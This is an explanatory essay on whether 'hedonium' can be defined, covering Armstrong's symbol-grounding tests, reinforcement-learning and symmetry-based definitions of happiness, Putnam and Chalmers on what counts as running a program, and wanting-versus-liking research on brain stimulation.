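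The set of environments matters because two things that always occur together in one setting may occur separately in another. Armstrong's example is a neural network that has learned to tell black cats from white dogs. During training, its output is as good a symbol for "black" as for "cat", and only something like a white cat or a black dog could distinguish the two meanings. A program that is supposed to be in constant bliss is never switched on but unhappy, so its symbol for happiness could just as well stand for being switched on.

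One reader of that post complained that the definition assumes what it should explain, since it starts with existing variables. People learn what a cup is by using cups, long before they have a word for them. An observer can use Armstrong's definition to check whether a variable tracks happiness, but only if the observer has another way of knowing when the agent is happy. Anyone can check a thermometer against another thermometer, but nobody has a second instrument for measuring happiness.

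### Three tests

Armstrong proposes three ways to check that a program's symbols are grounded and that its happiness is genuine.

One test of an agent's understanding is whether it can make decent predictions. The bar is very low. Someone who expects a person to die in a battle understands battles better than someone who expects the battle to wear "a white frilly dress". But to apply the test, we need to know what the agent means by "die" and "dress", which is what we were trying to find out. Armstrong therefore suggests looking at whether the agent wins bets or achieves goals it appears to have, because an observer can check this without translating anything.

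The next test is about how the symbols relate to each other. Armstrong mentions CYC, a project to build an AI from an enormous database of statements such as "All trees are plants". If such a database were large and complicated enough, there might be only one sensible way to match its symbols to the world. English words make this look easier than it is, because "Bill Clinton" makes us think of Bill Clinton. A fair test would start from sentences such as "Solar radiation waxes to the bowl of ambidexterous anger". An analyst would have to work out from the structure alone that "solar radiation" stands for Clinton, that "waxes" stands for belonging, and that the sentence means Clinton belongs to the collection of US presidents.

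In *Syntax semantics and symbol grounding simplified*, Armstrong gives a small example of how structure can narrow down meaning, since each guess about one symbol changes the odds on the others. Suppose that "gavagai" means either a rabbit or a cooked meal, and that "snark" probably means fur. If the agent gives "snark" a probability near 1 given "gavagai", then "gavagai" probably means a rabbit. If it gives a probability near 0, "gavagai" probably means a cooked meal.

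But an analyst with enough freedom could read almost anything into almost any text, so Armstrong gives more weight to simpler readings. He imagines an encyclopaedia in Linear A, an undeciphered script from ancient Crete. A short text in both Linear A and English would be enough to decipher the whole encyclopaedia. A random string as long as the encyclopaedia could also be translated into one, but the translation key would have to contain practically all the information itself.

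By this standard, the "My_happiness" program fails, because the key that translates it into suffering is as short as the one that translates it into happiness. A more complex agent is harder to misread, because an analyst who swapped happiness and suffering would also have to swap relief and injury, seeking and avoiding, and much else. The new reading would still have to fit the agent's behavior, such as running away from fires.

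An example in the same post shows how this test could go wrong for hedonium. Suppose that an agent feels fear and disgust together only when it is cold. An observer might treat the combination as a single symbol for "cold" and predict the temperature correctly, even though the agent has no such symbol. The mistake is harmless with temperature, but an observer who made it with happiness might fill the universe with something that usually accompanies happiness in ordinary minds.

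The remaining test is whether the agent's more abstract concepts have the features we would expect. For example, nostalgia for childhood should arise when the agent sees a house like the one it grew up in, and should lead to certain topics of conversation. A programmer could easily write a "nostalgia" node and connect it to a "childhood conversation" node, so Armstrong thinks the test is more informative when nobody designed the features in.

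*Which symbol grounding problem should we try to solve?* (2025) discusses an interactive robot whose success in communicating depends on settings that its programmers chose, and asks who the success is for. It compares such models to a model of lactation, which produces no milk. Signs of nostalgia that appeared in a program without anyone planning them would partly answer this objection, because the programmers would not have put them there deliberately. It would still be unclear whether the program felt nostalgic.

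Armstrong also distrusts neat diagrams of concepts because of the history of AI. "Good old-fashioned AI" tried to build intelligence out of explicit symbols and rules. In *AI prediction case study 3*, he draws from Searle's paper the prediction that this approach would fail because its supporters were attributing understanding to simple symbol manipulation. He thinks the more a design for hedonium resembles such a system, the more likely it is to contain no happiness.

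### Memory, expectation and room to explore

The word "anger" can convey its meaning in five letters only because the reader already knows a great deal about anger. A program can't rely on a reader's knowledge, and Armstrong uses three examples to show how much the program would have to contain instead.

Suppose the happy state involves building on the memory of one's happiest experience. The program then needs a concept of memory that would still be recognisable if someone renamed it "spatula". To have one, it must at least lay down many memories, retrieve them and use them. It also needs the contents of the happy memory and the emotions that go with it.

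Armstrong argues that the program itself must do the work of remembering every time it runs. A builder might try to save energy by storing the mind's memories once and having the program refer to them with a pointer, a short instruction of the form "memory is defined in location X". He argues that this fails because someone could put something completely different in location X without changing a single symbol of the program that runs.

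Requiring a program to actually recall its memories seems too strict. A person listening to music may recall nothing for a minute or two and still have memories. The ability to remember seems to be what matters for people, and a pointer to a complete memory system that would run if needed might give a program the same ability. But someone building hedonium has a reason to delete whatever the pointer refers to, since the loop never reads it. If they do, Armstrong's objection holds and the pointer is just a label.

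Suppose the program contains the thought "I expect happiness to increase". An expectation is about future observations, and whoever has it can be surprised and change their mind. Armstrong says the program must display a range of changing expectations to show that "expect" is more than a label. They shouldn't always be wrong, and probably shouldn't always be right either. But if the builder runs exactly the same program repeatedly, this expectation will be either always right or always wrong, and Armstrong thinks it will then no longer mean what an expectation should.

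The argument works best against very short loops. A longer loop could include an afternoon in which someone correctly expects tea and wrongly expects rain. The outcomes would be the same on every pass, but each pass would still contain a correct prediction, a wrong one and a moment of surprise. Armstrong also doubts whether a mind in such a loop, learning the same fact trillions of times, is really learning anything new.

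His last example is a person who values being able to explore the space around them. In a universe full of hedonium, they couldn't, because other copies would fill all the physical and virtual space. The program might contain the words "could explore", but a programmer could replace them with "couldn't explore" without changing anything that happens.

Suppose a man is reading happily in a room, unaware that someone has locked the door. He thinks he could leave. He is wrong, but we know what he means because he has walked out of many other rooms. If the builder of a hedonium copy had copied a real person at their happiest moment, the copy's memories would likewise trace back to that person's life. Someone who thinks that meaning comes from causal history, as in the Obama example, could therefore say that the copy understands "could explore" and is mistaken in thinking that it could. The copy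 would still fail Armstrong's tests, which measure what the agent can predict and do now.

### What grounded hedonium would look like

Armstrong ends by imagining a huge number of more complex programs, possibly with some randomness, that make choices, interact and explore. He says he probably wouldn't argue against grounding them as agents with emotions and then making them as happy as possible. But he isn't sure "hedonium" is the best word for agents with many features, one of which "happens to be extremely high happiness".

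*Why I Hope (Certain) Hedonic Utilitarians Don't Control the Long-term Future* tries to see the appeal of filling the universe with happy simulated people by picturing them learning skills, making art and pursuing goals. According to the paper, most people would already object to this future, though some utilitarians can persuade themselves that it is good. The paper also finds very little reason to think that maximising pleasure would lead to it. A supporter of hedonium would probably agree because, in their view, art and exploration use energy that could go into pleasure.

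One of Armstrong's readers thought he had changed the subject. He had started with a single happy moment copied across the universe and ended by asking how to make existing people happy while preserving their identity. "That's the point", Armstrong answered. He didn't think the single moment, copied that way, would count as a happy state at all.

The same reader thought that even if happiness did need some complexity, this would only limit how densely a builder could pack pleasure into the universe. The complexity needed might also be low, since an animal might be as happy as a human. Armstrong replied that hedonium that simple wouldn't contain an intelligent agent comparable to a human. He said that either hedonium has to be more complex than people expect, or the definition of happiness doesn't require a high-level agent. He favoured the first option and suggested that the minimum complexity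 might even exceed that of a human mind, because hedonium would also have to include surroundings rich enough to ground that mind.

A hedonist cares only about pleasure, so he would see nothing wrong with the second option. If a mouse can feel intense pleasure, he would be willing to build mice. A mouse also easily passes Armstrong's first test, since it can find food and avoid cats. So even if Armstrong is right that pleasure needs grounding, the smallest working unit might be a mouse in a small virtual field.

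Another reader brought up wireheading, the direct stimulation of the brain's reward system. The reader argued that filling the universe with wireheaded humans, or even disembodied human brains, would surely produce a lot of real pleasure but very few worthwhile experiences, and asked why running the same process on a computer should require us to create rich lives. Armstrong answered that the wireheaded humans might not feel real pleasure either. He asked, "If we could lobotomise them without changing anything, are they not already lobotomised?" He also asked in what sense they would still be human beings if they never had experiences and never used their memories.

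Armstrong applied the same principle to memory, arguing that an ability nobody uses might as well not be there. The principle gives him a reason to doubt that wireheaded people would still be living human lives. But the reader's point was about pleasure, and someone who had lost most of their abilities might still enjoy the warmth of the sun. Armstrong would have to show that the pleasure depends on the unused abilities.

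Other readers thought the discussion was premature because nobody knows how consciousness arises. Armstrong accepted that we may not need so much "mental infrastructure", but said we can't be sure. He described his post as an argument, not a conclusion. One reader added that we could copy happiness without understanding it by reproducing happy people in full, since anything we left out might be relevant.

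### The same argument applied to suffering

Armstrong also applies the argument in reverse, to the "mind crimes" that Nick Bostrom and others have worried about. An AI might simulate people to predict what they will do. If the simulations are good enough, the AI may create people who suffer and who die when the simulation ends.

To be sure of making happiness, we want symbols with only one possible meaning, but Armstrong says that to avoid making suffering, we want symbols that could mean something else. He imagines that the AI's prediction module returns a line of text about a man called Stuart who is suffering intensely and trying to repair his mangled arms. As long as we could safely give "suffering" another meaning, nobody has been hurt, just as novelists don't hurt anyone by describing a war. The AI as a whole still needs a well-grounded idea of suffering to avoid causing it, but the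 prediction module, which runs repeatedly, should treat the word as just a token.

Armstrong introduced his tests as ways to be sure that something is hedonium, and a program could fail them and still be happy. Reversing his argument to conclude that an ungrounded simulation is harmless requires a stronger premise, because we would have to know that nothing can suffer without grounding. Being wrong would also be worse, since running the simulation may torture someone, whereas a failed attempt at hedonium wastes resources.

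The line about Stuart's arms is harmless as text, but the process that produces it may not be. If the AI predicted Stuart's next action by modelling his pain in detail, the model would already contain most of the relations that Armstrong wants in hedonium. Armstrong's advice is therefore safest when crude predictions are good enough.

### If pleasure is a feeling that represents nothing

The most serious objection in the comments is that Armstrong's post is mainly about intelligence and meaning, while hedonium depends on subjective experience. The reader who raised it cited the philosopher Thomas Metzinger, who holds that a representation in the brain becomes conscious when the whole system can use it to guide attention, thought and action, the subject experiences it as happening now, and it is part of an experienced world. A dream could meet these conditions, since none of them requires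 the experienced world to match the real one.

In 2010, Searle described the Chinese Room as showing that running a program isn't enough for consciousness. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the original argument was about understanding and doesn't directly support that conclusion. Someone who separates understanding from consciousness can hold that a program might understand without being conscious, or that a robot might be about as conscious as a dog without understanding any language. In 2012, Harnad concluded that even a robot with grounded symbols would still lack feeling.

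Ned Block's 1978 thought experiment bears closely on the problem of hedonium. Block imagines the whole population of China phoning each other according to lists, so that the pattern of calls matches the pattern of neural activity in a person in pain. Many people find it hard to believe that the system itself would be in pain. Connecting the callers to a robot with cameras and legs would do much to link the system's symbols to the things they represent, but it is not obvious why this would make the pain any more believable.

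If pleasure is a feeling that represents nothing, as some felt-quality theorists think, then it can't fail to match the world, and most of Armstrong's case for large and varied programs no longer applies. A program wouldn't need a concept of memory, a record of good predictions or anywhere to explore to have this feeling, unless the builder chose a happy state that includes them. Armstrong's tests would also be unreliable, since an agent could pass all of them without feeling anything and a Boltzmann brain could fail them while feeling intense pleasure.

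The argument about swapping words still holds under any theory of pleasure, because it relies only on the fact that a program's labels can change while everything it does stays the same. A builder therefore can't make hedonium by writing "happiness" in the code, or check for it by reading the output.

More of Armstrong's argument holds if pleasure is an attitude, because an attitude has an object. Being pleased that one's team has won requires some understanding of teams and winning, so his demands seem reasonable in that case. Wanting a present sensation for its own sake requires much less, because the sensation is in the same mind as the want. Still, something has to make this attitude a want rather than an aversion. In people and animals, the difference shows in what they seek and avoid. If a loop never seeks or avoids anything, it may be impossible to say whether its builder has made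 a want or an aversion.

A felt-quality theorist should trust the advice about simulated suffering least. If pain, like happiness, is a feeling that represents nothing, a program could be in agony even if its symbols match nothing in the world. Making its vocabulary meaningless would only make the agony harder to notice.

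## Attempts to define happiness in computational or physical terms

A program's labels don't show what it feels, so a builder of hedonium must define happy states by what a system does or how it is physically arranged. One of the most exact definitions comes from reinforcement learning, a branch of AI in which a program, called an agent, receives a numerical reward after each action and learns to collect as much reward as it can.

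### Doing better than expected

Daswani and Leike (2015), in *A Definition of Happiness for Reinforcement Learning Agents*, propose that an agent is happy when things go better than it expected. At every step, the agent has an estimate, *V*, of the reward still to come. Later rewards count for less in this estimate. A reward one step further away counts for only a fraction *γ* of its size, a reward two steps further away for *γ*², and so on. The agent's happiness at a step is

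*r* + *γ* × *V*(after) − *V*(before),

where *r* is the reward it has just received and the two *V*s are its estimates before and after the step. AI researchers call this quantity the temporal difference error, and many learning programs use it to correct their estimates.

In one of Daswani and Leike's examples, Mary is relaxing on a plane when a flight attendant gives her a free drink. As she takes her first sip, she hears that the engines have failed. The drink is a small reward, but her estimate of the future is now much worse, so she is unhappy. If she had expected a crash all along, the news would hardly change her estimate, and she would be happy to have at least got a drink.

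Under Daswani and Leike's definition, an agent's happiness has two sources, luck and pessimism. They prove that an agent that fully understands its world has an expected happiness of zero, because it is no longer pessimistic and its good and bad luck cancel out on average. If nothing in that agent's world happens by chance, its happiness is exactly zero at every step.

A perfect moment in a loop is a world of this kind. Suppose each pass gives a reward of 1 and *γ* is 0.9. The rewards still to come are then worth 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + … = 10. Once the agent has learned this, its happiness on each pass is

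1 + 0.9 × 10 − 10 = 0.

A bigger reward makes no difference in the end. With a reward of 1,000, the learned value is 10,000 and the sum is again zero.

The happiness fades gradually as the agent learns. Suppose the agent starts out expecting nothing and, after each pass, corrects its estimate by a tenth of the error.

| Pass | Estimate before the pass | Happiness on that pass |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 1 |
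| 70 | 5 | 0.5 |
| 230 | 9 | 0.1 |
| 459 | 9.9 | 0.01 |

Each pass raises the estimate by a tenth of the happiness in that pass. The estimate can only rise from 0 to 10, so the total happiness across all passes can never exceed 100. A loop that ran for a billion years would contain hardly any more happiness than one that ran a thousand times. This closely resembles Plato's view that a perfect life would have no pleasure in it, because nothing could improve.

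A builder could try to keep the agent happy by raising the reward. To hold this agent's happiness at 1, the reward would have to rise by 0.01 on every pass, reaching about 10,000 after a million passes. The moment would then differ on each pass, and a cleverer agent would notice the trend and come to expect it.

Stopping the agent from learning takes far fewer resources. Daswani and Leike point out that an agent whose estimate stays below a certain level, whatever happens, will be happy at every step. In the example, an agent that always expects 0 has a happiness of 1 on every pass. If it always expects −1,000,000, its happiness is 1 − 900,000 + 1,000,000 = 100,001. After each pass it still expects a catastrophe, but one that counts for a tenth less because it is a step further away. Daswani and Leike object that such an agent wouldn't do anything sensible, but that hardly matters for hedonium,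 which doesn't have to do anything. On this definition, the hedonium that takes the fewest resources would therefore be an agent with a huge negative number in its memory that nothing ever corrects, though few hedonists would recognise this as the happiest possible state.

The definition also doesn't reliably measure how happy an agent is. If a programmer doubles every reward, the agent's happiness doubles once it has adjusted its estimates, even though its situation is otherwise the same. Daswani and Leike accept that only the sign of the happiness value is useful for comparing two agents, so we can tell that one is happy and another unhappy, but not which of two happy agents is happier. A builder would need to make that second comparison to get the most pleasure from a given amount of energy.

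Daswani and Leike tested the definition on data from a smartphone game in which 18,420 people chose between gambles and guaranteed points, and rated their happiness every two or three rounds. The definition's predictions had an average correlation of 0.56 with the ratings. A model by Robb Rutledge and his colleagues, who ran the experiment, reached 0.60, and a simple tally of rewards reached 0.59. Daswani and Leike call their result inconclusive. Players could expect to win very little on average, so doing well and doing better than expected were almost the same thing. Separating the two would require people who expected large rewards and got them, as an agent does in a loop it has learned.

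### The size of the reward

Daswani and Leike never claim that their agents feel anything, and they distinguish happiness from *pleasure*, which they equate with reward. A hedonist could therefore accept their mathematics and aim for the highest reward. The agent in the loop would then score 1 on every pass, however well it predicted what was coming.

Reward has no natural zero point. If an agent must choose between two endless loops, one giving a reward of 1 per pass and the other 2, and the discount factor *γ* is 0.9, the loops have values of 10 and 20, so it chooses the second. Subtracting 5 from every reward changes the rewards to −4 and −3 and the values to −40 and −30, and the agent still chooses the second by the same margin. In an endless task, adding any constant *d* to every reward adds *d*/(1 − *γ*) to the value of every plan, so the best plan stays the same. If happiness were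 the size of the reward, subtracting 5 would make a pleasant life painful, even though the agent would behave exactly as before.

We learn more from an agent that can quit. If quitting gives a reward of 0 from then on, the agent will stay when the loops give rewards of 1 and 2, and quit when they give −4 and −3. Its choice shows whether it prefers the loop to whatever follows quitting. Even this doesn't give us an absolute zero point for reward, because a programmer could also subtract 5 from the reward after quitting, and the agent would then stay. A loop with no exit gives us no evidence of this preference, and a builder trying to save energy would have no reason to include one.

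*Are Happiness and Suffering Symmetric?* (Tomasik, 2015) includes an imaginary dialogue about where to put the zero point between pain and pleasure for an agent whose rewards lie between 0 and 1. One speaker puts it at 0.5, so that a reward of 0.7 makes up for a reward of 0.3. The other replies that this choice is arbitrary. If the zero point were at 1, most of the agent's experiences would be suffering.

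Human pleasure and pain are easier to tell apart because they have many effects. In a list that Tomasik quotes, the AI pioneer Marvin Minsky says that both often draw attention to part of the body, and both make it hard to think about anything else. But pain makes us move away from its cause, want it to end and learn not to repeat our mistake, while pleasure makes us move closer, want it to last and learn to do the same again. A loop that never moves or learns lacks most of the effects that distinguish pleasure from pain.

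### Symmetry in the experience

Michael Johnson, a co-founder of the Qualia Research Institute (QRI), looks for pleasure in the structure of experience instead of in what an agent does. In *Principia Qualia*, Johnson (2017) assumes that every experience corresponds to a mathematical object with exactly the same structure, and that this structure is rich and probably includes a geometry. He also assumes that how good an experience feels is a real quantity, which we could in principle calculate from the object. He then argues that pleasantness is a simple property of an experience as a whole, and proposes that it is the object's symmetry.

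A symmetry is a change that leaves an object as it was. A square has eight, four reflections and four rotations (counting the rotation that does nothing). According to QRI's *PrincipiaQualia*, a summary of the book, Johnson's preferred measure is the number of symmetries. He admits that this number may be impossible to calculate for the foreseeable future. Nobody has the mathematical object for a single real experience, and large objects are hard to analyse. Moving one point can destroy a symmetry, but an object with more points may have more dimensions and so more ways of being symmetrical. Johnson doesn't know which effect would be greater in something as complex as a human mind.

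His evidence comes partly from music. Infants of two and four months seem to prefer consonant sounds, and hearing two favourite songs at once is worse than hearing one. He suggests that music's heavy patterning makes it more pleasant than evolution can easily explain, and that patterning may be close to what pleasure is. One reader replied that symmetry might only trigger pleasure, not be the same thing as pleasure. The reader added that rage and nausea can feel good to people who stop resisting them, which suggests that our attitude towards a feeling makes it bad.

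A mind that repeats the same experience in a loop would be much happier under Johnson's theory than under Daswani and Leike's. Johnson treats pleasantness as a property of each moment of experience, so the millionth repetition is as pleasant as the first, even if the mind knows exactly what is coming. Wanting the moment to repeat would affect its pleasantness only if it changed how symmetrical the experience was.

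Johnson proposes three tests that don't require the mathematical object itself.

- More pleasant brain states should be easier to compress, other things being equal, because a symmetrical pattern repeats itself and so has a short description.
- Weak magnetic pulses directed at the thalamus, a structure deep in the brain, should feel much better at harmonious frequencies than at slightly mistuned ones.
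- Electrical stimulation of the vagus nerve through the ear should feel better when it is in time with harmonious music than when it isn't.

In the magnetic test, the harmonious frequencies begin at 1, 2 and 4 cycles per second and the mistuned ones at 1.01, 2.01 and 3.98. No pair differs by more than 0.07 cycles per second. If the two patterns started in step, they would be almost identical for the first second or so, so volunteers would need much longer sessions to feel any difference. But the test has the great advantage that few other theories of pleasure would predict any difference. Johnson wrote that he couldn't afford to run it. By 2021 he and his colleagues had published no peer-reviewed brain-imaging test of the theory, though they were analysing recordings of meditators and of people who had taken MDMA.

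The 2025 review *Meditation and complexity* bears indirectly on the compression test. It found that brain activity tends to be more complex during meditation than during ordinary rest, most consistently in experienced meditators. Complex signals are generally harder to compress, so if meditation is more pleasant than rest, this counts against Johnson's prediction. The review also found that regular practice lowers the complexity of a meditator's brain activity outside meditation, which might count in the prediction's favour. But the review compared meditation with rest, not pleasant states with unpleasant ones, and Johnson's prediction applies only when people are equally conscious in both states.

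A builder who searched for the most compressible brain states might also find agony as easily as bliss. As evidence for the theory, QRI says that extreme experiences, both very good and very bad, tend to contain little information, which would make them easy to compress. To distinguish bliss from agony, Johnson links pleasure to symmetry (a major chord), pain to *antisymmetry* (nails on a chalkboard) and neutral experiences to a lack of either (white noise). He chose not to work out a measure of pain because he feared that the information would be dangerous, presumably because it would also help someone build dolorium.

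The LessWrong post *a review of principia qualia* objects that Johnson moves too quickly from the symmetry of an experience to the symmetry of a physical system. If physical symmetry were enough for happiness, uniform rocks would be happy. A defender can answer that a rock has no experience to be symmetrical, but pure symmetry may be hard to combine with experience. Johnson starts from integrated information theory, which uses a quantity called Φ to measure how conscious a system is. The review quotes his observation that Φ "drops very rapidly" as symmetry increases, so the most symmetrical system would be barely conscious. If a mind's value depended on both symmetry and Φ, the best hedonium would be more symmetrical than a brain but less symmetrical than a crystal, though nobody can yet calculate the ideal degree of symmetry.

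Johnson replied that symmetry often appears at many scales at once, so a theory that starts from physics might still explain complex experiences. He also rejected the reviewer's impression that he wants to fill the universe with pleasure, and said he now believes in virtue ethics.

If integrated information theory is correct, the choice of hardware also matters for hedonium. Giulio Tononi, who developed the theory, argues that a digital computer would experience next to nothing even if it faithfully simulated a human brain. On this view, hedonium would need hardware with the right physical structure, whatever software it ran.

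The theory is still far from a design. Qualia Computing's post *Hedonium*, written by an admirer of the idea, tries to convey what hedonium would be like through a long list that includes "perfectly round spheres", children's laughter and the music of Enya, and adds that hedonium would be far beyond any of them. The list may give readers some idea of the intended feeling, but it doesn't specify what to build.

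### What illusionists would build

Jack Thompson, who argued on the EA Forum in 2026 that illusionists should try to build hedonium, thinks it is a mistake to search for a special property behind experience. Illusionists accept that a burnt finger hurts, but deny that the hurt is something private and indescribable beyond what is happening in the person's body and brain. Thompson compares their opponents to a nineteenth-century biologist who learns how living things grow, reproduce and keep themselves stable, and then asks which of these abilities generates life. The question is mistaken because life consists of these abilities and is not a further thing that one of them produces.

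On the illusionist view, a builder should study what happens in the brain when people judge that they are feeling pleasure, including which representations the brain uses, what those representations make the person likely to do, and why people describe pleasure as they do. The builder would then reproduce the relevant processes with as few resources as possible. Thompson gives illusionism about a 60% chance of being true and argues that people who don't accept it should be interested in the project too.

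Suppose this research led someone to build a loop with only some of the processes involved in human pleasure. It could hold the judgement "this is good" and concentrate on it, but it couldn't seek more of anything or remember what it enjoyed. An illusionist who knew all this would have no further question about whether the loop *really* felt happy, but would still have to decide whether its state was worth creating.

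Thompson recognises that this is a separate problem. People tend to laugh with pleasure and curse in pain. Many animals do neither, but it would be strange to say that their pleasures and pains don't matter. We therefore have to decide which parts of pleasure matter morally. Someone who believes in a separate inner feeling can answer that the parts that produce this feeling matter. An illusionist can't give that answer, and has to explain in purely material terms what makes pleasure good. Thompson has doubts about whether anyone can do this, and says that hardly anyone has seriously tried, apart from a few papers by the philosopher François Kammerer.

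Two illusionists might agree on every fact about a machine and still disagree about whether it was hedonium, because one valued the judgement that things are good and the other valued the seeking and savouring that normally go with it. No experiment would settle their dispute, and this could undermine the whole attempt to define hedonium. People may think pleasure is good largely because it seems to have the special inner quality that illusionists say it lacks. Anyone who stopped believing in that quality might then need a new reason to create even a small amount of pleasure.

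### Could a rock run the program?

Defining pleasure by what a program does assumes that there are facts about which program a physical system is running. In 1988 the philosopher Hilary Putnam argued that it is far too easy for a physical system to count as running a given program. He considered finite automata, which are simple abstract machines with a fixed list of states and a rule for which state follows which.

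Suppose an automaton alternates between two states, A and B. A rock's atoms are in a slightly different arrangement each second, so we can number its arrangements over four seconds from 1 to 4. If we define "A" as "arrangement 1 or 3" and "B" as "arrangement 2 or 4", the rock goes through A, B, A and B, just as the automaton does. With other definitions, the same four seconds would match any other sequence of four states. If going through the right sequence were enough for bliss, the rock would be in both bliss and agony.

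In the early 1990s, Searle wrote that the wall behind him was running WordStar, a word processor, because some pattern in the movement of its molecules had the same structure as the program. He concluded that whether something is a computer depends on how an observer interprets it. If that were right, nobody would need to build hedonium, since they could reinterpret the matter that already exists.

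David Chalmers replied in 1996 that Putnam's definitions cover only what the rock happened to do. A calculator that shows 4 when someone enters 2 + 2 would have shown 5 if they had entered 2 + 3. To run a program, a system must be built so that it would also have followed the program's rules from states it never enters.

Chalmers found that this condition alone was too weak, because a rock that contains a clock and has a dial on the side can meet it. We can assign one dial setting to each of the automaton's possible starting states, then label every combination of setting and time with the state the automaton would have reached by then. The rock now follows the rules from every starting state, so it runs the automaton, provided the automaton takes no input.

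He therefore turned to programs whose states have many parts. Each part has to correspond to a separate part of the physical system, and the physical parts have to affect one another in the way the program requires. If a program's state consists of 100 switches, there are about 10³⁰ possible combinations, and the system must be able to respond correctly to each. A brain or a computer can be organised this way, but it would be an extraordinary coincidence if a rock were.

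Hedonium is an awkward case for Chalmers's reply because the usual design is a simple loop that takes no input. Such a loop is easier to find in ordinary objects than a system that takes input. Chalmers also accepts that everything runs an automaton with only one state, so if hedonium were a single unchanging state with no parts, every rock would already be hedonium. A builder who relies on his reply has to give the loop many interacting parts that would respond correctly even to combinations of states that never arise. A recording of the loop would not meet this condition, even though it would go through the same states in the same order.

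Johnson's theory avoids the problem of programs but has a similar problem with mathematical objects. Suppose a square represents a certain experience. Pushing its top edge sideways turns it into a slanted parallelogram. Every point of the square corresponds to one point of the parallelogram, so either shape could record the same information. But the square has eight symmetries and the parallelogram usually has only two. Objects with the same structure must have the same symmetries, but someone still has to decide whether the shape's angles are part of its structure or just a feature of the drawing.

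QRI's *Symmetry Theory of Valence* acknowledges that the theory would be ill-defined if the choice of mathematical object were arbitrary. It suggests that once we know which physical processes make up an experience, the right object may be their physical description. Until then, it recommends the object that takes the least processing to obtain from brain data. This is a sensible rule for choosing between descriptions, but the object it selects may not be the one whose symmetry matches how the experience feels.

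### Which state is the pleasant one

Suppose Chalmers is right and a machine really is running a reinforcement-learning program in a loop. The machine stores its reward and value estimates as voltages. One engineer reads the reward as 1 and the value estimate as 10. Another reads the same voltages as −4 and −40. Both readings fit everything the machine does and would have done in other circumstances, because subtracting 5 from every reward and 50 from every estimate doesn't change the learning rule. We therefore can't tell from the machine's causal structure whether its reward is positive or negative. This is like Armstrong's point about swapping labels, except that here the machine meets strict conditions for running the program.

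Daswani and Leike's definition works better because both engineers calculate the same happiness. For the learned loop, 1 + 9 − 10 and −4 − 36 + 40 both equal zero. If a pass went unexpectedly well, they would also agree on how much happiness it contained.

But a third engineer could put a minus sign in front of every number and describe the machine as minimising costs instead of maximising rewards. Where the others find a happiness of 1, this engineer finds an error of −1. In an ordinary agent the disagreement is only about words, because we can see that the agent chooses lower costs and conclude that a negative error is a pleasant surprise. If the builder has removed the machinery for making choices, however, there are no choices to observe. The learning rule works equally well with all the signs reversed, so nothing in the loop distinguishes a pleasant surprise from an unpleasant one.

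Chalmers's reply explains what it takes to run a program and was not meant to settle this question. He thinks further laws of nature connect a system's organisation with its experience. Such a law might make one pattern pleasant and another painful, even in a loop that never chooses anything. We would have to discover that law separately, probably by studying beings who can tell or show us how they feel.

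Without such a law, the safest design would keep the mind's ability to seek some states and avoid others. The builder could give the mind a way out of the loop and check whether it chose to stay. Staying would at least be evidence that it preferred the loop to the alternative. But the machinery for choosing would use energy on every pass, even though the loop would not need it after the check.

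## How much of a mind can be left out

Bostrom's AI simulates only the brain's reward circuitry and leaves out almost everything else. Research suggests that much of this circuitry makes an animal want more stimulation but gives it little or no pleasure. Earlier experiments let rats and people stimulate their own brains, and some pressed the switch hundreds of times an hour. For decades this looked like evidence that one small region of the brain could be blissful if kept active, in which case a builder of hedonium could copy that region and little else.

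### Rats and patients with a switch

In the 1950s, James Olds and Peter Milner of McGill University put electrodes into rats' brains, with results that the neuroscientists Morten Kringelbach and Kent Berridge describe in Scientific American's *New Pleasure Circuit Found in the Brain*. Rats kept returning to the corner of a box where they had received a small jolt, and Olds and Milner could use the current to steer them almost anywhere. Some rats chose the current over food. When a lever let them stimulate themselves, some pressed it more than 1,000 times an hour. Once the current was turned off, they pressed a few more times and then fell asleep.

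Robert Heath, a psychiatrist at Tulane University, implanted electrodes in the brains of patients with epilepsy, schizophrenia and severe depression. During stimulation, people who had been almost catatonic with despair smiled, talked and even giggled, but their symptoms returned when it stopped. Heath gave a few patients a button to stimulate themselves. One of them, patient B-19, was a 24-year-old man whom Heath was trying to cure of depression and of his attraction to men. He pressed the button about 1,500 times in three hours and protested vigorously when the session ended.

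Heath reported that the stimulation gave B-19 "feelings of pleasure, alertness, and warmth (goodwill)". Kringelbach and Berridge doubt this. They found no evidence in the literature that any patient with these electrodes had found them expressly pleasurable. B-19 never exclaimed that it felt nice. The current gave him an urge for sex and gave another patient a strong desire to drink.

Neither side has much evidence. The word "pleasure" comes from the summary by Heath, who believed he had found the brain's pleasure centre. But people don't always say when they are enjoying themselves, so B-19's silence proves little. The button presses are the most reliable part of the record, and they show only that he wanted to continue.

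### Wanting and liking

In *Evolving Concepts of Emotion and Motivation*, Berridge (2018) separates "wanting" (being driven towards something) from "liking" (the reaction of enjoying it). He puts both words in quotation marks because he thinks either process can occur without anyone feeling it. Until the late 1980s, he and his colleagues assumed that the two always went together. To test this, they needed a sign of enjoyment that didn't depend on effort or choice, so they observed rats' facial expressions.

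*Lateral hypothalamus, nucleus accumbens, and ventral pallidum roles in eating and hunger* (Castro, Cole and Berridge, 2015) explains the test. A researcher runs a liquid through a tube into the rat's mouth, so the rat doesn't have to approach it or decide to drink. If the liquid is sweet, the rat sticks out its tongue and licks its paws. If it is bitter, the rat gapes and rubs its chin. Human babies and apes make some of the same faces. These reactions are more than reflexes to a particular taste. Rats usually gape at very salty water, but they lick at it when their bodies are short of salt. They also gape at sugar if it has previously been paired with nausea.

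Dopamine, a chemical messenger that many scientists had thought was the source of pleasure, turned out to affect wanting much more than liking. Mice with unusually high dopamine ran faster towards sweet food but licked their lips no more than other mice. Rats that had lost nearly all their dopamine would starve unless someone fed them, yet they still made the usual happy faces when they tasted sugar. Electrical stimulation of the lateral hypothalamus, a region deep in the brain, made rats eat more than four times as much, but it didn't increase their liking of sugar and may have made them more disgusted by it.

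People can also say what they feel, so evidence from them is more direct. Berridge cites studies in which drugs that block dopamine reduced how much people said they wanted more food or cocaine, but not how much they said they liked it. L-DOPA raises dopamine but doesn't make ordinary people report more pleasure. At least 15% of Parkinson's patients on certain newer drugs that act like dopamine develop compulsions, such as gambling or shopping, and they don't seem to enjoy these activities more than before.

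A builder might copy the tissue under one of Olds and Milner's electrodes and run it in a loop. If that tissue mainly produces wanting, the result might be endless craving. Anyone who defines pleasure as a wish for an experience to continue might still call this pleasure, but most hedonists would not. Some Parkinson's patients find their compulsions disturbing, so the loop could be closer to dolorium than to hedonium.

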